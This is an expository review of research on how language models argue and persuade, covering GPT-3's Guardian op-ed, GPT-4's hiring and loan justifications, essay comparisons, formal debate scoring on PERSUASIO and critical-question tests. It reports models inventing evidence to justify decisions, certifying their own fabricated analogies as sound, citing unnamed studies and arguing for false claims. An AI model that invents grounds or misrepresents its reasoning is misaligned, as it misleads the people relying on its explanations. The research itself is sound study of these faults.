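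This argument still does little to reassure a worried reader. The conclusion that nobody need fear AI depends on a further premise, that a servant of humans is no threat to humans, and "humans" then shifts in meaning from the people the machine serves to everyone. A machine could serve some people and harm others, as a guard dog obeys its owner and bites other people. Hinton and Wagemans expect an immediate rebuttal and suggest that a human writer would perhaps have foreseen it. In Wachsmuth and colleagues' terms, the argument may be cogent by itself, but it does badly on global sufficiency, which requires answers to foreseeable objections.

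Nine of the article's 17 paragraphs contained a recognisable argument. Hinton and Wagemans report five analyses in full, leaving out two repetitions and two passages that argued against the assigned conclusion. One of the five arguments passed. Besides the two failures above, they rejected an argument that AI needs attention because living things do, and one that robots should have rights because "we" have them.

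The five arguments were of five different types, all familiar from human writing, so GPT-3 had clearly learned the forms. Hinton and Wagemans trace its failures to relevance, inference and identity. It strayed from the question, the links between its premises and conclusions were too weak, and it lost track of who was speaking. The argument for robot rights shows the last problem best, because its supposed author, a robot, wrote that robots "are just like us".

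### How far to trust the verdicts

Editors assembled the *Guardian* article from parts of each of eight texts that GPT-3 produced. On the day of publication, The Next Web (2020) complained that without the originals it was hard to tell whether the model or the editors deserved the credit. An opinion editor defended the choice in Press Gazette's *Guardian opinion editor was blown away by AI written comment piece*, saying that the paper edits human writers in the same way and that the piece represented "what the best outputs of GPT-3 can be". *The Guardian* later printed one of the eight texts in full and described problems with the others, including random lists from the internet.

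The five arguments are therefore presumably better than the rest of GPT-3's output. Hinton and Wagemans reply that each argument stands in its own paragraph and does not depend on the others. That seems right for the arguments they analyse. But it doesn't support their other remark, that contradictions within the article show a lack of consistency over longer texts, since the contradictory sentences may have come from different outputs.

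Rocci and D'Agostino object that an analysis of a single case is "hardly significant". Five arguments from one edited text can show that GPT-3 was capable of these mistakes, but not how often it made them. Hinton and Wagemans also did not apply the procedure to a human-written opinion piece on the same subject, though they recommend such comparisons for the future.

The verdicts also depend on how charitably the analyst rewrites each passage. Hinton and Wagemans try rewording the argument about rights as "Robots should be given rights by people, because robots are just like people", and find they could accept this version, although it is off the subject. Two of the five arguments would then pass. A stricter analyst could reduce the number to zero by rejecting the premise about programming, because nobody writes a language model's behaviour line by line.

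A charitable reading can also move a fault from one part of an argument to another. The premise that every living thing needs attention is false, since most organisms do well without any. Hinton and Wagemans take "living thing" to mean a complex emotional being like a human, which makes the premise acceptable but undermines the analogy with AI. The procedure makes such interpretive decisions visible, which a general impression of a text cannot do.

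Although the title of their study refers to persuasiveness, Hinton and Wagemans did not ask any readers whether they were persuaded. They inferred that arguments this weak were unlikely to persuade anyone. They may well have been right about GPT-3, but the later experiments with conspiracy theories show that the inference is unreliable.

### GPT-4's reasons for hiring and lending

In *The Fallacy of Explainable Generative AI*, Musi and Palmieri (2024) had GPT-4, a more capable model, choose whom to hire as a data scientist and whom to give a £15,000 loan. It had to justify each choice in three sentences, using an analogy, a cause and its effect, or a counterfactual (a claim about what would have happened otherwise). They wrote four prompts for each decision, ran each prompt 30 times and classified the answers by hand.

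| Prompt | Hiring | Loan |
|---|---|---|
| Details of two applicants | always chose Mary Jones | always chose James Smith |
| Three names and no details, with an instruction to think step by step | refused to choose in 74% of runs | refused in 43% of runs |
| The same, plus a critical question about the justification | refused in all runs but one | always refused |
| Three names and no details; write all three kinds of justification, question each and repeat those that pass | always chose someone | always chose someone |

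When GPT-4 had the details, its preference for Smith was at least defensible, because Smith owed £4,500 on credit cards and Jones owed £15,000. GPT-3.5, the older model, preferred Jones in 93% of runs and sometimes gave the false reason that she owed less. GPT-4 mostly justified the loan by comparing Smith with similar past customers, although the prompt had described none.

Musi and Palmieri class 23% of GPT-4's hiring justifications and 7% of its loan justifications under this prompt as hallucinations. They use the word for content that conflicts with the data or makes no sense, and also for justifications that don't match the kind of reasoning the model said it was using. They also found inconsistencies. For example, one answer counted Jones's degree in computational social science as the STEM degree the job required, while another called it "not explicitly STEM". They conclude that the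 model lacks a consistent framework of beliefs. But a reader who saw only one of these answers could not have noticed the contradiction.

Some of Musi and Palmieri's verdicts are also debatable. GPT-4 generated an argument that Jones's experience building conversational agents was analogous to the language-processing work in the new job. They call this misleading because the job also required skills with other kinds of data, such as images. But the job description listed natural language processing as a main focus, so the analogy was relevant even if it did not cover every skill required.

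GPT-4 had only the applicants' names, so the reasonable answer was to decline to choose, and it often did. How often depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. It declined almost every time when a critical question was added, but never when the last prompt required every kind of justification, although it still had only their names. When it did choose, it usually made up the evidence, such as a high credit score, a record of leading a team or experience of teaching at a university.

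GPT-4 also mislabeled its own reasoning at times. In one answer it labeled its reasoning causal, then recommended Smith for the loan because of a high credit score, which "numerous cases in the past" had linked to repayment on time. Musi and Palmieri class this as an analogy with earlier borrowers, not a causal argument. It could equally be read as a causal claim supported by past cases, so some of these mismatches may come from the classification.

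The last prompt was meant to catch bad arguments by making GPT-4 check its own justifications. In slides for a seminar at Imperial College London, Musi and Palmieri show a run in which GPT-4 recommended Giovanni Ferrari because he had a doctorate in data science and had published significant research, just like "our successful current team member, Laura". GPT-4 then checked whether the two cases were really alike, concluded that they were, and marked the argument as free of fallacy. But the prompt gave only Ferrari's name and didn't mention Laura, so GPT-4 had invented the matching qualifications that it used to justify the comparison.

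The questions were part of the problem. The question about analogies was about likeness, not whether the facts were true, so the model could pass it by inventing two matching people. The question about causal arguments was whether the effect had only one cause, but a good causal argument only needs a cause that makes the effect more likely. Little in a career or a household budget has only one cause, and GPT-4 rejected 97% of its causal justifications for the loan. The preference for analogies that Musi and Palmieri observed under this prompt may therefore be due more to their questions than to GPT-4.

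The figures in Musi and Palmieri's study offer little support for their view that this prompt produced the soundest and most persuasive explanations. They counted hallucinations in 6% of the answers to the last prompt and in 3% of GPT-4's choices under the second. These figures exclude the made-up qualifications, which Musi and Palmieri treated separately because the prompts had asked for a justification without supplying any data. They also did not test the explanations on readers, and they describe the study as a pilot.

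Their broader point is close to the facsimile problem: even a sound justification may not explain how the model arrived at its choice.

Newer models were not always more careful. According to the slides, GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model from 2024, always chose a candidate when given only names. It also used analogies that could illustrate a claim but gave no reason to believe it, such as comparing a candidate's experience with the training of a "seasoned athlete".

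### Machine essays beside human ones

Comparisons with human writing need larger collections of texts. Herbold, Hautli-Janisz and colleagues (2023), in *AI, write an essay for me*, compared essays on 90 topics, such as whether schools should teach children to compete or to cooperate. Each topic had one essay that a student had posted on an online forum, one by GPT-3.5 and one by GPT-4. They asked 111 secondary-school teachers to rate up to six essays each, without saying who or what had written them.

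| Criterion, scored from 0 to 6 | Students | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic and completeness | 3.58 | 4.24 | 4.54 |
| Logic and composition | 3.64 | 4.29 | 4.64 |
| Language mastery | 3.90 | 5.03 | 5.25 |
| Average of all seven criteria | 3.69 | 4.36 | 4.68 |

Both models beat the students on every criterion. The largest gap was in language mastery, which is unsurprising because the students were not native English speakers and had posted their essays to get help with them. The teachers, who were not native speakers either, had half an hour to read six essays and give each one seven scores, or about five minutes per essay. Scores for "logic and composition" given under these conditions probably reflect tidy paragraphs at least as much as sound inferences.

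Herbold and colleagues say that invented facts are not a problem in essays of this kind because the topics call for reflection more than facts, but they report no systematic fact-check. The ratings do show that by the spring of 2023 experienced graders were giving machine-written essays good marks for staying on topic and for organization. GPT-3's passages about blood and gore would probably not have earned similar marks.

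Jiang and Hyland (2024), in *Does ChatGPT write like a student?*, compared how writers address their readers in 145 essays by British students and 145 by GPT-4 on the same subjects. They counted engagement markers, which include questions, personal asides, instructions to the reader and words such as "we" and "you". The students used 16.99 of these per 1,000 words and GPT-4 used 5.40. The students asked 134 questions, compared with GPT-4's six, and made 91 personal asides, such as "(hopefully in the near future)", where GPT-4 made none.

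Jiang and Hyland believe that this made the students' essays more persuasive, but they did not test the essays on readers, and they acknowledge that more markers do not necessarily make a better text. The prompts may also explain part of the difference. In their example prompt, they told GPT-4 that it was competent in academic writing and asked for 16 essays on transport at once, which is likely to produce formal and rather uniform prose.

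One of Jiang and Hyland's inferences is doubtful from the standpoint of argumentation theory. They counted expressions such as "obviously" and "of course" as appeals to logical reasoning. GPT-4 never used them this way, which they take as a hint that it struggles with critical and analytical thinking. But writing "obviously" before a claim does not support it. If the claim is in dispute, the word presents it as common ground, which breaks a rule of critical discussion. By that standard, the students' essays might have been slightly better without the word.

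Raffini, Macori and colleagues (2025), in *How Persuasive Could LLMs Be?*, paid more attention to the arguments themselves. In April 2025 they had 62 students paste one of two prompts into ChatGPT, then studied the resulting texts. One prompt asked whether to encourage robots in care for the elderly, and the other whether a four-day working week raises productivity. The texts about robots were much alike. Most had six paragraphs, with a thesis in the first, supporting arguments and objections in the middle four, and a restatement in the last. Even the openings varied little, from "As populations age worldwide" to "As the global population ages".

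Most of the debate posts that Wachsmuth and colleagues rated handled objections poorly. The ChatGPT texts did raise objections, but Raffini and colleagues found the answers to them thin. One text conceded that robots cannot replace human warmth, then said only that this shows the need for "a balanced, complementary approach".

That reply has some merit, because the objection is about robots replacing carers and the proposal is for robots to assist them. But a critic could then ask why a care home with a subsidised robot would keep as many nurses, and the writer gives no reason to think it would. In another passage, the writer claims that "many studies suggest" that social robots reduce loneliness, but names none.

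After reading, nine of the 30 students in the robot group said their concerns had decreased, 14 reported no change and seven said their concerns had grown. Raffini and colleagues suggest that the texts may have put readers off by avoiding the ethical questions. That is possible, but the study had no control group, and people are not very good at reporting how their opinions have changed.

### Which faults have lasted

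These later studies do not describe GPT-3's confusion about who was speaking, but its trouble with relevance lasted longer. In Rocci and D'Agostino's course, students asked ChatGPT to reply to an opinion article, then analysed and revised the reply. In at least three of the 15 exercises, ChatGPT rewrote the article's case instead of opposing it. Even when it did oppose the article, it typically engaged very little with the article's arguments. When one student supplied only the headline, ChatGPT made up an article and replied to that. The students reliably corrected false references, but several polished the style and overlooked the missing counterarguments.

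The best evidence on newer models comes from *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026). They collected 1,039 short essays that people had written for 195 debates in *The New York Times*, along with longer ones from *Boston Review*, and had five models from different companies write on the same questions. For the newspaper debates, 77% of the models' typical main arguments substantially matched one that a human contributor had made. So the models mostly made points that people consider relevant.

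Newer models also seem to state more of their reasoning. *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (2026) describes a collection of arguments in which the machine-written ones, many by GPT-5 and its updates, left fewer premises unstated than the human-written ones. Explicit premises can still be weak, but an analyst with fewer gaps to fill has less room to be generous or harsh, so verdicts on these texts should depend less on charity than the verdicts on GPT-3 did.

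Some model-written arguments also rely on unnamed sources. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Abdulhai, White and colleagues had a model sort essays by the kinds of argument they contained. People who relied heavily on a language model produced essays with more statistics and expert opinion, while people who wrote for themselves drew more on personal experience. Statistics and expert opinion can be better evidence than one person's experience, but only if they stand up to critical questions, which a reader can't ask about an unnamed expert. One of the model-written arguments that Kim and colleagues quote begins "Research indicates that sex offenders have lower recidivism rates". The claim may well be true, but a reader would have to find the research to check it.

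Kim and colleagues found that human writers more often supported their case with specifics, such as the flooding after Hurricane Sandy or a proposal to separate bicycle lanes from traffic. The models tended to use abstract statements, for instance that security breaches create "significant externalities". Such general premises are hard to refute, but they need further argument before they support a particular conclusion.

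The similarity that Raffini and colleagues noticed among texts from one model also extends across companies. Kim and colleagues call an argument unique if no other argument in the same group and debate substantially matches it. Because large groups offer more chances of a match, they calculate how likely an argument is to remain unmatched in a random sample of fixed size:

probability = C(n − 1 − d, m − 1) / C(n − 1, m − 1)

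Here n is the number of arguments in the group, d is how many of the others match this one, m is the sample size and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Suppose nine people contribute to a debate and one of them makes the same argument as two others. In a sample of five that includes this person, the chance that neither of the other two appears is C(6, 4) / C(8, 4), which is 15/70, or about 21%. The group's rate is the average of this chance over all the arguments.

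In the newspaper debates, 65.3% of the human main arguments were unique by this measure, compared with 3.4% of the models'. Some of the gap probably arises because editors have reason to choose contributors who will say different things. But the models also repeated one another's supporting points. Among essays that shared a main argument, 41.0% of the human supporting points were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'. Giving a model the main argument, background and tone of different human contributors raised its rate to only 18.4% on average.

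Kim and colleagues say that they measured the diversity of the models' arguments, not their quality, so their results do not show that the arguments are bad. Several models may choose the same argument because it is the best one available. But a reader who consults three chatbots may mistake their agreement for three independent opinions, or may never see a less common objection that would have changed the outcome.

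Asking each model for a varied set of essays helped somewhat. A typical model then covered about half of the distinct main arguments people had made. The five models together covered 73.9%, including nearly every argument made by several people but only 67.8% of those made by just one.

The models also took milder positions. On questions with two clear sides, 76.1% of the human essays argued strongly for one side, compared with 63.4% of the models' essays. A writer can state a mild position with complete confidence, so this result is compatible with what Herbold and colleagues found in a different model, GPT-4, which hardly ever used phrases such as "I think" or "in my opinion" and used fewer modal verbs than the students. When Kim and colleagues asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models gave much the same answer, that people should keep up the hygiene that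 prevents disease and give up the neurotic pursuit of sterility. That answer contains no "may" or "might", but hardly anyone would disagree with it, so the writer has very little to defend.

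## Debates scored by formal rules and by audiences

A debate tests an argument against an opponent, but it isn't obvious how to decide who won. In February 2019, IBM's Project Debater argued for preschool subsidies against the champion debater Harish Natarajan, and lost because he gained more of the audience's votes. Slonim, Bilu and colleagues (2021), in *An autonomous debating system*, point out that 79% of the audience already favoured subsidies, so the machine could win over at most 21%, while Natarajan could win over up to 87%.

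Votes also don't show whether the winner gave better reasons, so some argumentation theorists study debates in which rules rather than an audience determine the winner.

### Six moves and a record of commitments

*Formal systems for persuasion dialogue* (Prakken, 2006) describes what most formal dialogue systems have in common. Two people disagree about a proposition, and each tries to persuade the other. The rules determine which moves a speaker may make, how each move changes the speaker's commitments, and when the debate ends. They don't cover strategy, which is how a speaker chooses among the permitted moves.

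Each speaker has a commitment store, a running list of the propositions that the speaker has publicly accepted. There are six common moves.

| Move | What the speaker does | Effect on the speaker's store | Typical replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | asserts a proposition | adds the proposition | ask why, claim the opposite, concede |
| Why | asks for reasons | none | give reasons, retract |
| Since | gives reasons for a proposition | adds the reasons | ask why about a reason, concede a reason |
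| Concede | accepts the other side's proposition | adds the proposition | none |
| Retract | withdraws a proposition | removes the proposition | none |
| Question | asks whether the other side accepts a proposition | none | claim it, claim the opposite, decline to commit |

A commitment is a public position, which may differ from what the speaker believes. Prakken mentions a defendant who knows they are guilty but maintains their innocence. In what Prakken calls pure persuasion, public positions alone decide the outcome. The person who made the original claim loses as soon as they retract it and wins as soon as the opponent concedes it. Other systems let a third party decide, as a court does when it convicts someone who never confesses.

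Suppose Anna claims that the town library should open on Sundays, which adds the claim to her store. Ben asks why. Anna answers that many people work on the other six days, and this reason goes into her store too. Ben concedes the reason, which adds it to his store as well, but he claims that the library should stay closed on Sundays. When Anna asks why, he answers that Sunday staff cost twice as much, and she concedes this. Nobody has won yet, because each has conceded a reason but not the other's main claim. Anna then says she no longer thinks the library should open on Sundays. This retracts her original claim, so the debate ends and Ben wins.

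Ben has not shown that the library should stay closed. Anna could have replied that the council could save the money by closing the library on a quiet weekday, but the rules don't require her to find the best reply. Prakken's own example ends similarly. A man gives up the claim that his car is safe as soon as someone mentions its high top speed, although he could have answered that he never drives fast.

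### The same debaters, scored twice

Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, compared formal victories with an audience's judgements. They built PERSUASIO, a platform based on Prakken's framework, where two debaters take turns writing up to five sentences. A language model labels each sentence as one of the six moves and updates the commitment stores. A debater loses by retracting their own opening claim or conceding the opponent's. If nobody has lost after 40 turns, or after 30 minutes when a human is taking part, the debate is a draw.

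The human debaters were 13 computer science undergraduates at the University of Liverpool, who did not know whether they were facing a person or a model. The models were GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium, each in three versions:

- In the base version, one model writes the whole reply.
- In the multi-agent version, one component works out which moves the rules allow, others write three candidate sentences for each, another picks the most persuasive, and the last removes repetition.
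- The retrieval version works like the multi-agent one, but the software also looks up relevant arguments in a database of political debate. It uses them as examples and to write a political persona for the model.

All 192 debates were about the trade-offs of government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare. The researchers assigned each debater a left-wing or right-wing position. Models debated each other 144 times, students debated models 36 times, and students debated each other 12 times.

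For the audience ranking, 3,234 people in the UK read pairs of four-turn excerpts from different debates. They decided which of two speakers, both arguing from the same political side, had "presented the more persuasive arguments", or called it a tie. Seven people judged each of 1,386 pairs, which produced 9,702 judgements. The readers did not see whole debates or learn who had won, so the two rankings used different material as well as different standards. The study did not measure whether the readers changed their minds.

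### Turning wins into a ranking

Many of the debaters never met, and a simple count of wins would favour those who had easy opponents. Robinson and colleagues therefore used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each debater a strength, written θ, and assumes that the chance of debater i beating debater j depends only on their two strengths:

probability that i beats j = e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ)

Suppose two debaters have strengths of 1.2 and 0.5. Raising the constant e (about 2.718) to those powers gives about 3.32 and 1.65, so the first debater should win 3.32 / (3.32 + 1.65), or about 67%, of their debates. In practice, software starts with the recorded wins and searches for the strengths that best fit them. A debater can rank above someone they never met by doing better against opponents they both faced.

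The researchers counted a draw as half a win for each side. For the audience ranking, they counted each reader's preference as a win. They rescaled the published strengths to run from 0 for the weakest debater to 1 for the strongest, so the published values no longer fit the formula.

### Where the models finished

| Model and version | Place with the audience | Place under formal scoring |
|---|---|---|
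| GPT-4o, retrieval | 1 | 13 |
| Grok 3, retrieval | 2 | 14 |
| GPT-4o, base | 3 | 4 |
| Grok 3, multi-agent | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-4o, multi-agent | 5 | 11 |
| Mistral Medium, retrieval | 6 | 5 |
| Mistral Medium, multi-agent | 7 | 8 |
| Mistral Medium, base | 8 | 2 |
| Grok 3, base | 9 | 12 |

The audience placed all nine model versions above all 13 students. Under formal scoring, a student the audience ranked 15th came first, and students took five of the top ten places. (The paper's text gives six, but its ranking shows five.) The audience's two favorite model versions finished 13th and 14th.

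Robinson and colleagues call this a substantial drop for the models. The models' average place fell from 5th to 8th, but three of the nine versions rose, and two of the six that fell lost only one place. Because the nine versions started in the first nine places, their average could only go down, so some drop was likely even if formal scoring were just a noisier measure of the same skill.

The researchers measured the distance between the rankings as the share of debater pairs that the two put in opposite orders. The result was 0.381, or 88 of 231 pairs. Identical rankings would score 0, and unrelated ones would average 0.5. Debaters moved an average of 5.5 places between the two rankings. The study includes no significance test, but with 22 debaters, two unrelated rankings would come at least this close about 6% of the time. The rankings are probably related, but only weakly.

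Most of that connection comes from comparisons between models and students. Under formal scoring, the model still ranked higher in 90 of the 117 pairs of one model and one student, and students filled the bottom eight places. Among the students alone, the formal ranking reversed the audience's order in exactly half of the pairs, which is what chance would produce. Among the models alone, it reversed 22 of 36. Both methods mostly ranked the models above these students, but they differed on which models and which students were best. These results support the claim that audiences and formal rules produce different rankings more than the claim that models are worse than people at formal debate.

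Robinson and colleagues report that the multi-agent design consistently helped with the audience, but GPT-4o's audience ranking fell from 3rd to 5th with it. Under formal scoring, the design raised Grok from 12th to 3rd but lowered GPT-4o from 4th to 11th and Mistral from 2nd to 8th. Adding retrieval to the multi-agent version improved all three models' audience rankings. Under formal scoring, it raised Mistral from 8th to 5th but lowered GPT-4o from 11th to 13th and Grok from 3rd to 14th.

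The system's design may explain some of the falls. Whenever the rules allow a concession, one component drafts three sentences conceding the point, and the component that chooses among drafts can select one. The researchers told the choosing component that concessions and retractions are the least persuasive moves, but a base model is not given drafted concessions at all. They did not test whether supplying these drafts made a difference.

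Readers often disagreed about individual excerpts. Their agreement score was 0.188, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Still, men and women produced almost the same overall ranking, as did left-leaning and centrist readers. Right-leaning readers' ranking was somewhat closer to the formal one. Robinson and colleagues speculate that these readers gave more weight to logic, but the group was so small that the difference could be noise.

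### What a formal loss means

The study does not report how many debates ended in a concession, a retraction or a draw, so it is unclear how much the formal ranking reveals. A model that ran out of good replies would have received the same score as one that yielded out of excessive politeness.

On PERSUASIO, a debater who never yields cannot lose. Prakken notes that speakers can often keep asking "why" forever, because each answer supplies a new premise to challenge. This would lead to a draw, which counts as half a win. A speaker who never retracts anything, the kind Walton and Krabbe worried about, would therefore do fairly well. A reasonable debater who gives way to a good objection would lose, even though giving way helps to resolve the disagreement.

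The platform also doesn't test whether a debater's reasons support the claim. Prakken describes systems in which a formal logic checks this, but PERSUASIO labels a sentence as a "since" move by its place in the exchange. A debater could answer "why?" with an irrelevant or invented statistic and still continue the debate. Robinson and colleagues call the formal result "logical persuasiveness" and conclude that polished rhetoric is not reliably logically sound. A formal loss doesn't establish that conclusion, though it may be true, because a sound case and an unsound one earn the same score if neither debater gives way.

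Each model also judged for itself whether it had lost. The researchers chose this because people in a debate usually recognise when their position has collapsed. They acknowledge that some models may be too deferential and others too stubborn, and recommend that future studies use a neutral judge. The labels cover only explicit agreement and withdrawal, so hedging a claim until hardly anything is left of it does not count as retracting it.

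GPT-4o labelled the moves in every debate with a student. In a test on 60 sentences, it scored about 0.6 on a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and mistaken labels. Many of the errors came from confusing "why" with "question", a mistake that can't end a debate. Without those two labels, the score was about 0.75. A second check of whether a sentence conceded the opponent's opening claim probably caught some of the remaining errors, but a single mistake about such a concession could still reverse a result.

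The students' rankings are especially uncertain. The 13 students made 60 appearances in debates, fewer than five each on average, while the model versions averaged 36 debates each. None of the students faced Mistral Medium, whose base version came second. The students' debates also had a time limit, while debates between models could run to 40 turns. If many of the students ran out of time, the half-wins for draws would have pulled them towards their opponents' level.

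The debaters were also novices. Some told the researchers that they didn't know the difference between left-wing and right-wing positions, which must have made it hard to defend one. The three models were old by the standards of 2026, and nobody has published the same comparison with newer ones. Even with better models and debaters, debates on one broad political topic would provide limited evidence about argument in general.

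### Why debaters concede

A model may concede because its case is weak. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), models tried to persuade people of factual claims. They conceded in 8.0% of conversations when they had to defend a false claim, but in only one of 1,467 when they had to defend a true one. So a model that concedes on a question with a known answer was very probably defending the wrong side.

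Almost half of the concessions came from one question about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day. The models had to argue that it reaches half of its ten-day size on day five, although simple arithmetic gives day nine. Arithmetic cannot settle whether the state should spend more on welfare, so the pattern may not carry over to the PERSUASIO debates.

Human persuaders conceded in 39 of 614 conversations, more often than any of the models. In 41% of these cases, they conceded in their first message, so losing the argument can hardly have been the reason. Perhaps they disliked defending something they knew to be false.

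*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) instructed the debating models never to concede or abandon their side, and left the verdict to a judge. Under PERSUASIO's scoring, debaters who followed that instruction would always draw.

People can also concede a debate without changing their minds. In de Wynter and Yuan's *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2025), participants debated topics they chose, preferably ones on which they had strong opinions. In 28 of the debates, they faced GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers had given the rules of DE, a formal dialogue system for educational debates. Because the model at first sometimes challenged every statement point by point, the researchers limited the number of questions and added rules for conceding.

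The human side conceded in 10 of the 28 debates, but only 11% of participants, or about three people, reported having changed their position. Some may have conceded to be polite or to finish. Others may have been unable to think of a reply but still confident that one existed. The sample is small, but it suggests that a formal win should not be treated as evidence that the loser was persuaded.

### Debating without understanding

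De Wynter and Yuan also wanted to know whether language models understand the debates they can sustain. The full collection contained 51 debates, including 10 against ordinary ChatGPT and 13 between models. Five professional annotators extracted the arguments and judged, among other things, whether each had reasons, whether the reasons were relevant, and whether the speaker had addressed counterarguments. They also scored each argument's strength and named the winner of each debate. Four other models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, then did the same task with the same instructions.

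The models agreed poorly with the annotators. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement ranged from 0 to 0.6 depending on the model and the criterion, while the annotators averaged 0.86 among themselves on the criteria for arguments. The models tended to repeat one label and often judged that a passage was not an argument. They also contradicted their own scores, declaring the side with the higher total for its arguments the winner in 55% of their verdicts, compared with 73% for the annotators.

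The experiment does not establish De Wynter and Yuan's conclusion that models can argue successfully without understanding what they are arguing about. The models that annotated the transcripts were not the ones that had debated, so the results can't show that any debater failed to follow its own debate. Labelling a transcript is also a different task from debating, and a good debater might struggle to apply an annotator's definition of a relevant reason, much as a fluent speaker can struggle to label the parts of a sentence. Even the human annotators agreed only moderately (0.41) on who had won.

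The results do show that fluent debating is poor evidence of an ability to assess arguments. This is consistent with Musi and Palmieri's pilot study, in which GPT-4 failed to detect that it had invented the facts behind its own justifications.

The researchers converted the debates to audio, with two similar synthetic male voices, and played them to three groups of five people. The group that did not know AI was involved reported changing their position in 62% of cases. The rate was about 34% both in the group that knew at least one speaker was an AI and in the group that knew exactly which speakers were. With groups this small, the difference could easily be due to who happened to be in each one. The two informed groups were also more critical of the models' arguments, although many of these listeners said that the knowledge had not influenced their verdict.

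The formal rules may have made the model a better debater, since participants rated its persuasive skill at 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.1 for ChatGPT. The annotators' verdicts can't confirm this because the paper reports them inconsistently. Humans won more often against the model with the rules according to one passage, but more often against ChatGPT according to another.

### Experienced debaters before an audience

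Audiences favor models less heavily when the human opponents are stronger. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) held 100 Oxford-style debates, in which one side supports a motion and the other opposes it. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024, faced 20 experienced human debaters over six turns. For each debate, five raters who didn't know who had written which side picked a winner and scored both sides from 0 to 100 on 11 dimensions of quality.

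The model won 51.2% of the time, which over 100 debates is indistinguishable from an even contest. It ranked sixth of the 21 debaters by average score. In the PERSUASIO study, however, the audience preferred every model version to every student. Llama's result suggests that the students' inexperience partly explains this preference, although the models and tasks also differed.

The individual scores are more informative about the gap between persuading and arguing well. The model generally scored higher than the humans on presentation, such as clarity, confidence and formality, and about the same on most dimensions of substance, such as convincingness, evidence and originality. Presentation therefore seems to have been its main advantage, although the raters generally did not find its content weaker. Raters are not fact-checkers, however, and may mistake an invented study for good evidence.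 Convincingness is also closer to effectiveness than to cogency, so some of the substance scores also measure an audience's impression of an argument.

The raters' opinions tended to move towards the side they named as the winner, whether it was the model or a human. The better debater may have persuaded them, or they may have given the win to whichever side they had come to agree with. Audience verdicts make these two explanations hard to tell apart, which is one reason to use formal scoring despite its faults.

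The humans did better here than in the elite debaters' contest, where the models were newer and could write far more than their opponents. Here the humans also had the more familiar task of winning over judges.

### Repeating an argument in new words

Later turns in a debate can be fluent and on topic but add nothing new. *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* (Lai, 2026) measured how often models return to earlier arguments. Four models from 2025 and 2026 (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3) debated each of 71 motions from a world student championship in six languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. Each debate had eight turns of four or five sentences.

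Another model extracted up to four arguments from each turn. Software then converted each argument into a list of numbers, with similar lists for arguments that have similar meanings. It used these lists to compare each argument with every earlier one in the same debate. An argument's score is its highest similarity to any earlier argument, and a turn's score is the average of its arguments' scores. For example, a turn with two arguments that score 0.80 and 0.60 scores 0.70.

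The debates in Chinese scored about 0.05 higher than those in English, and no other language differed consistently from English. Most of the gap probably comes from the measuring software. When Lai translated the Chinese debates into English and scored them again, the gap shrank from 0.047 to 0.009, although a further check suggested that a small difference in content remained.

Telling the models to add a new argument, example or consideration in every turn lowered the similarity scores in all six languages, so some of the repetition was avoidable. Lai used Gemini 3.5 Flash as a judge, and it tended to give debates with higher similarity lower marks for how well the arguments developed and for the quality of the final arguments. However, the new instruction clearly raised marks only in English, for engagement and final quality.

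High similarity is not always a fault, because a rebuttal has to return to the argument it answers and may share most of its content. When people labelled 200 pairs of claims by hand, their judgements of repetition correlated only weakly with the software's scores, at about 0.2. The highest-scoring pairs included rebuttals and refinements as well as real repetition. Telling them apart requires looking at how the later argument responds to the earlier one, which similarity in meaning does not measure.

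Lai's debaters were all models, so the results can't show whether people would have repeated themselves less. Human debaters restate their case on purpose, especially in closing speeches, because listeners forget. Restating an argument may well be good rhetoric, but it doesn't answer the other side's objections.

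## Tests of how models defend their arguments when questioned

A poor debate opponent may never find the weak point in an argument. In a September 2026 study, Henselmans and colleagues replaced the opponent with critical questions. Nine models gave verdicts on 200 moral dilemmas, then answered the standard questions for the argument scheme they had used. The dilemmas have no agreed answers, so models are scored on how well they defend their verdicts, and two models can score highly for opposite verdicts.

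### The four phases

The dilemmas come from MoralChoice, a collection of short scenarios, each with two possible actions. The researchers used only scenarios in which neither action is clearly better, and left out both options. The models could therefore propose any course of action, including a conditional one.

1. The model gives its verdict. The researchers keep both the reasoning it writes beforehand and the justification it presents to the reader, and run the remaining phases separately on each text.
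2. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as a judge, picks the most prominent scheme in the text, usually from a list of thirteen that the researchers considered relevant to moral questions. It rewords the scheme's critical questions to fit the people and stakes in the dilemma, without adding facts.
3. The model answers each question. These answers are its defence.
4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 score the defence independently.

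The judges score each answer 1 (not met), 2 (partly met) or 3 (fully met) on each of Govier's conditions: acceptability, relevance and adequate grounds. They also score the whole defence for acceptability, relevance and sufficiency, here meaning how adequately the model dealt with the full set of questions. The researchers convert the marks to 0, 0.5 and 1. A defence fails if it gets the lowest mark on any of these conditions. A separate mark for commitment stability shows whether the model held its position but does not count towards failure.

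Nine models, 200 dilemmas and two texts make 3,600 possible defences. The researchers lost 200 of these because OpenAI encrypts GPT-5.4's prior reasoning, and eleven more to refusals and software errors. The two judges each scored the remaining 3,389 defences, producing 6,778 sets of scores.

### An invented example

This dilemma is invented, but it is similar in kind to the ones in the study:

> Omar drives the only bus in a rural district. An elderly passenger, who takes it to a clinic every week, has been unable to pay since her husband died. The company requires drivers to turn away anyone without a ticket. A free pass for people in hardship takes three weeks to arrive.

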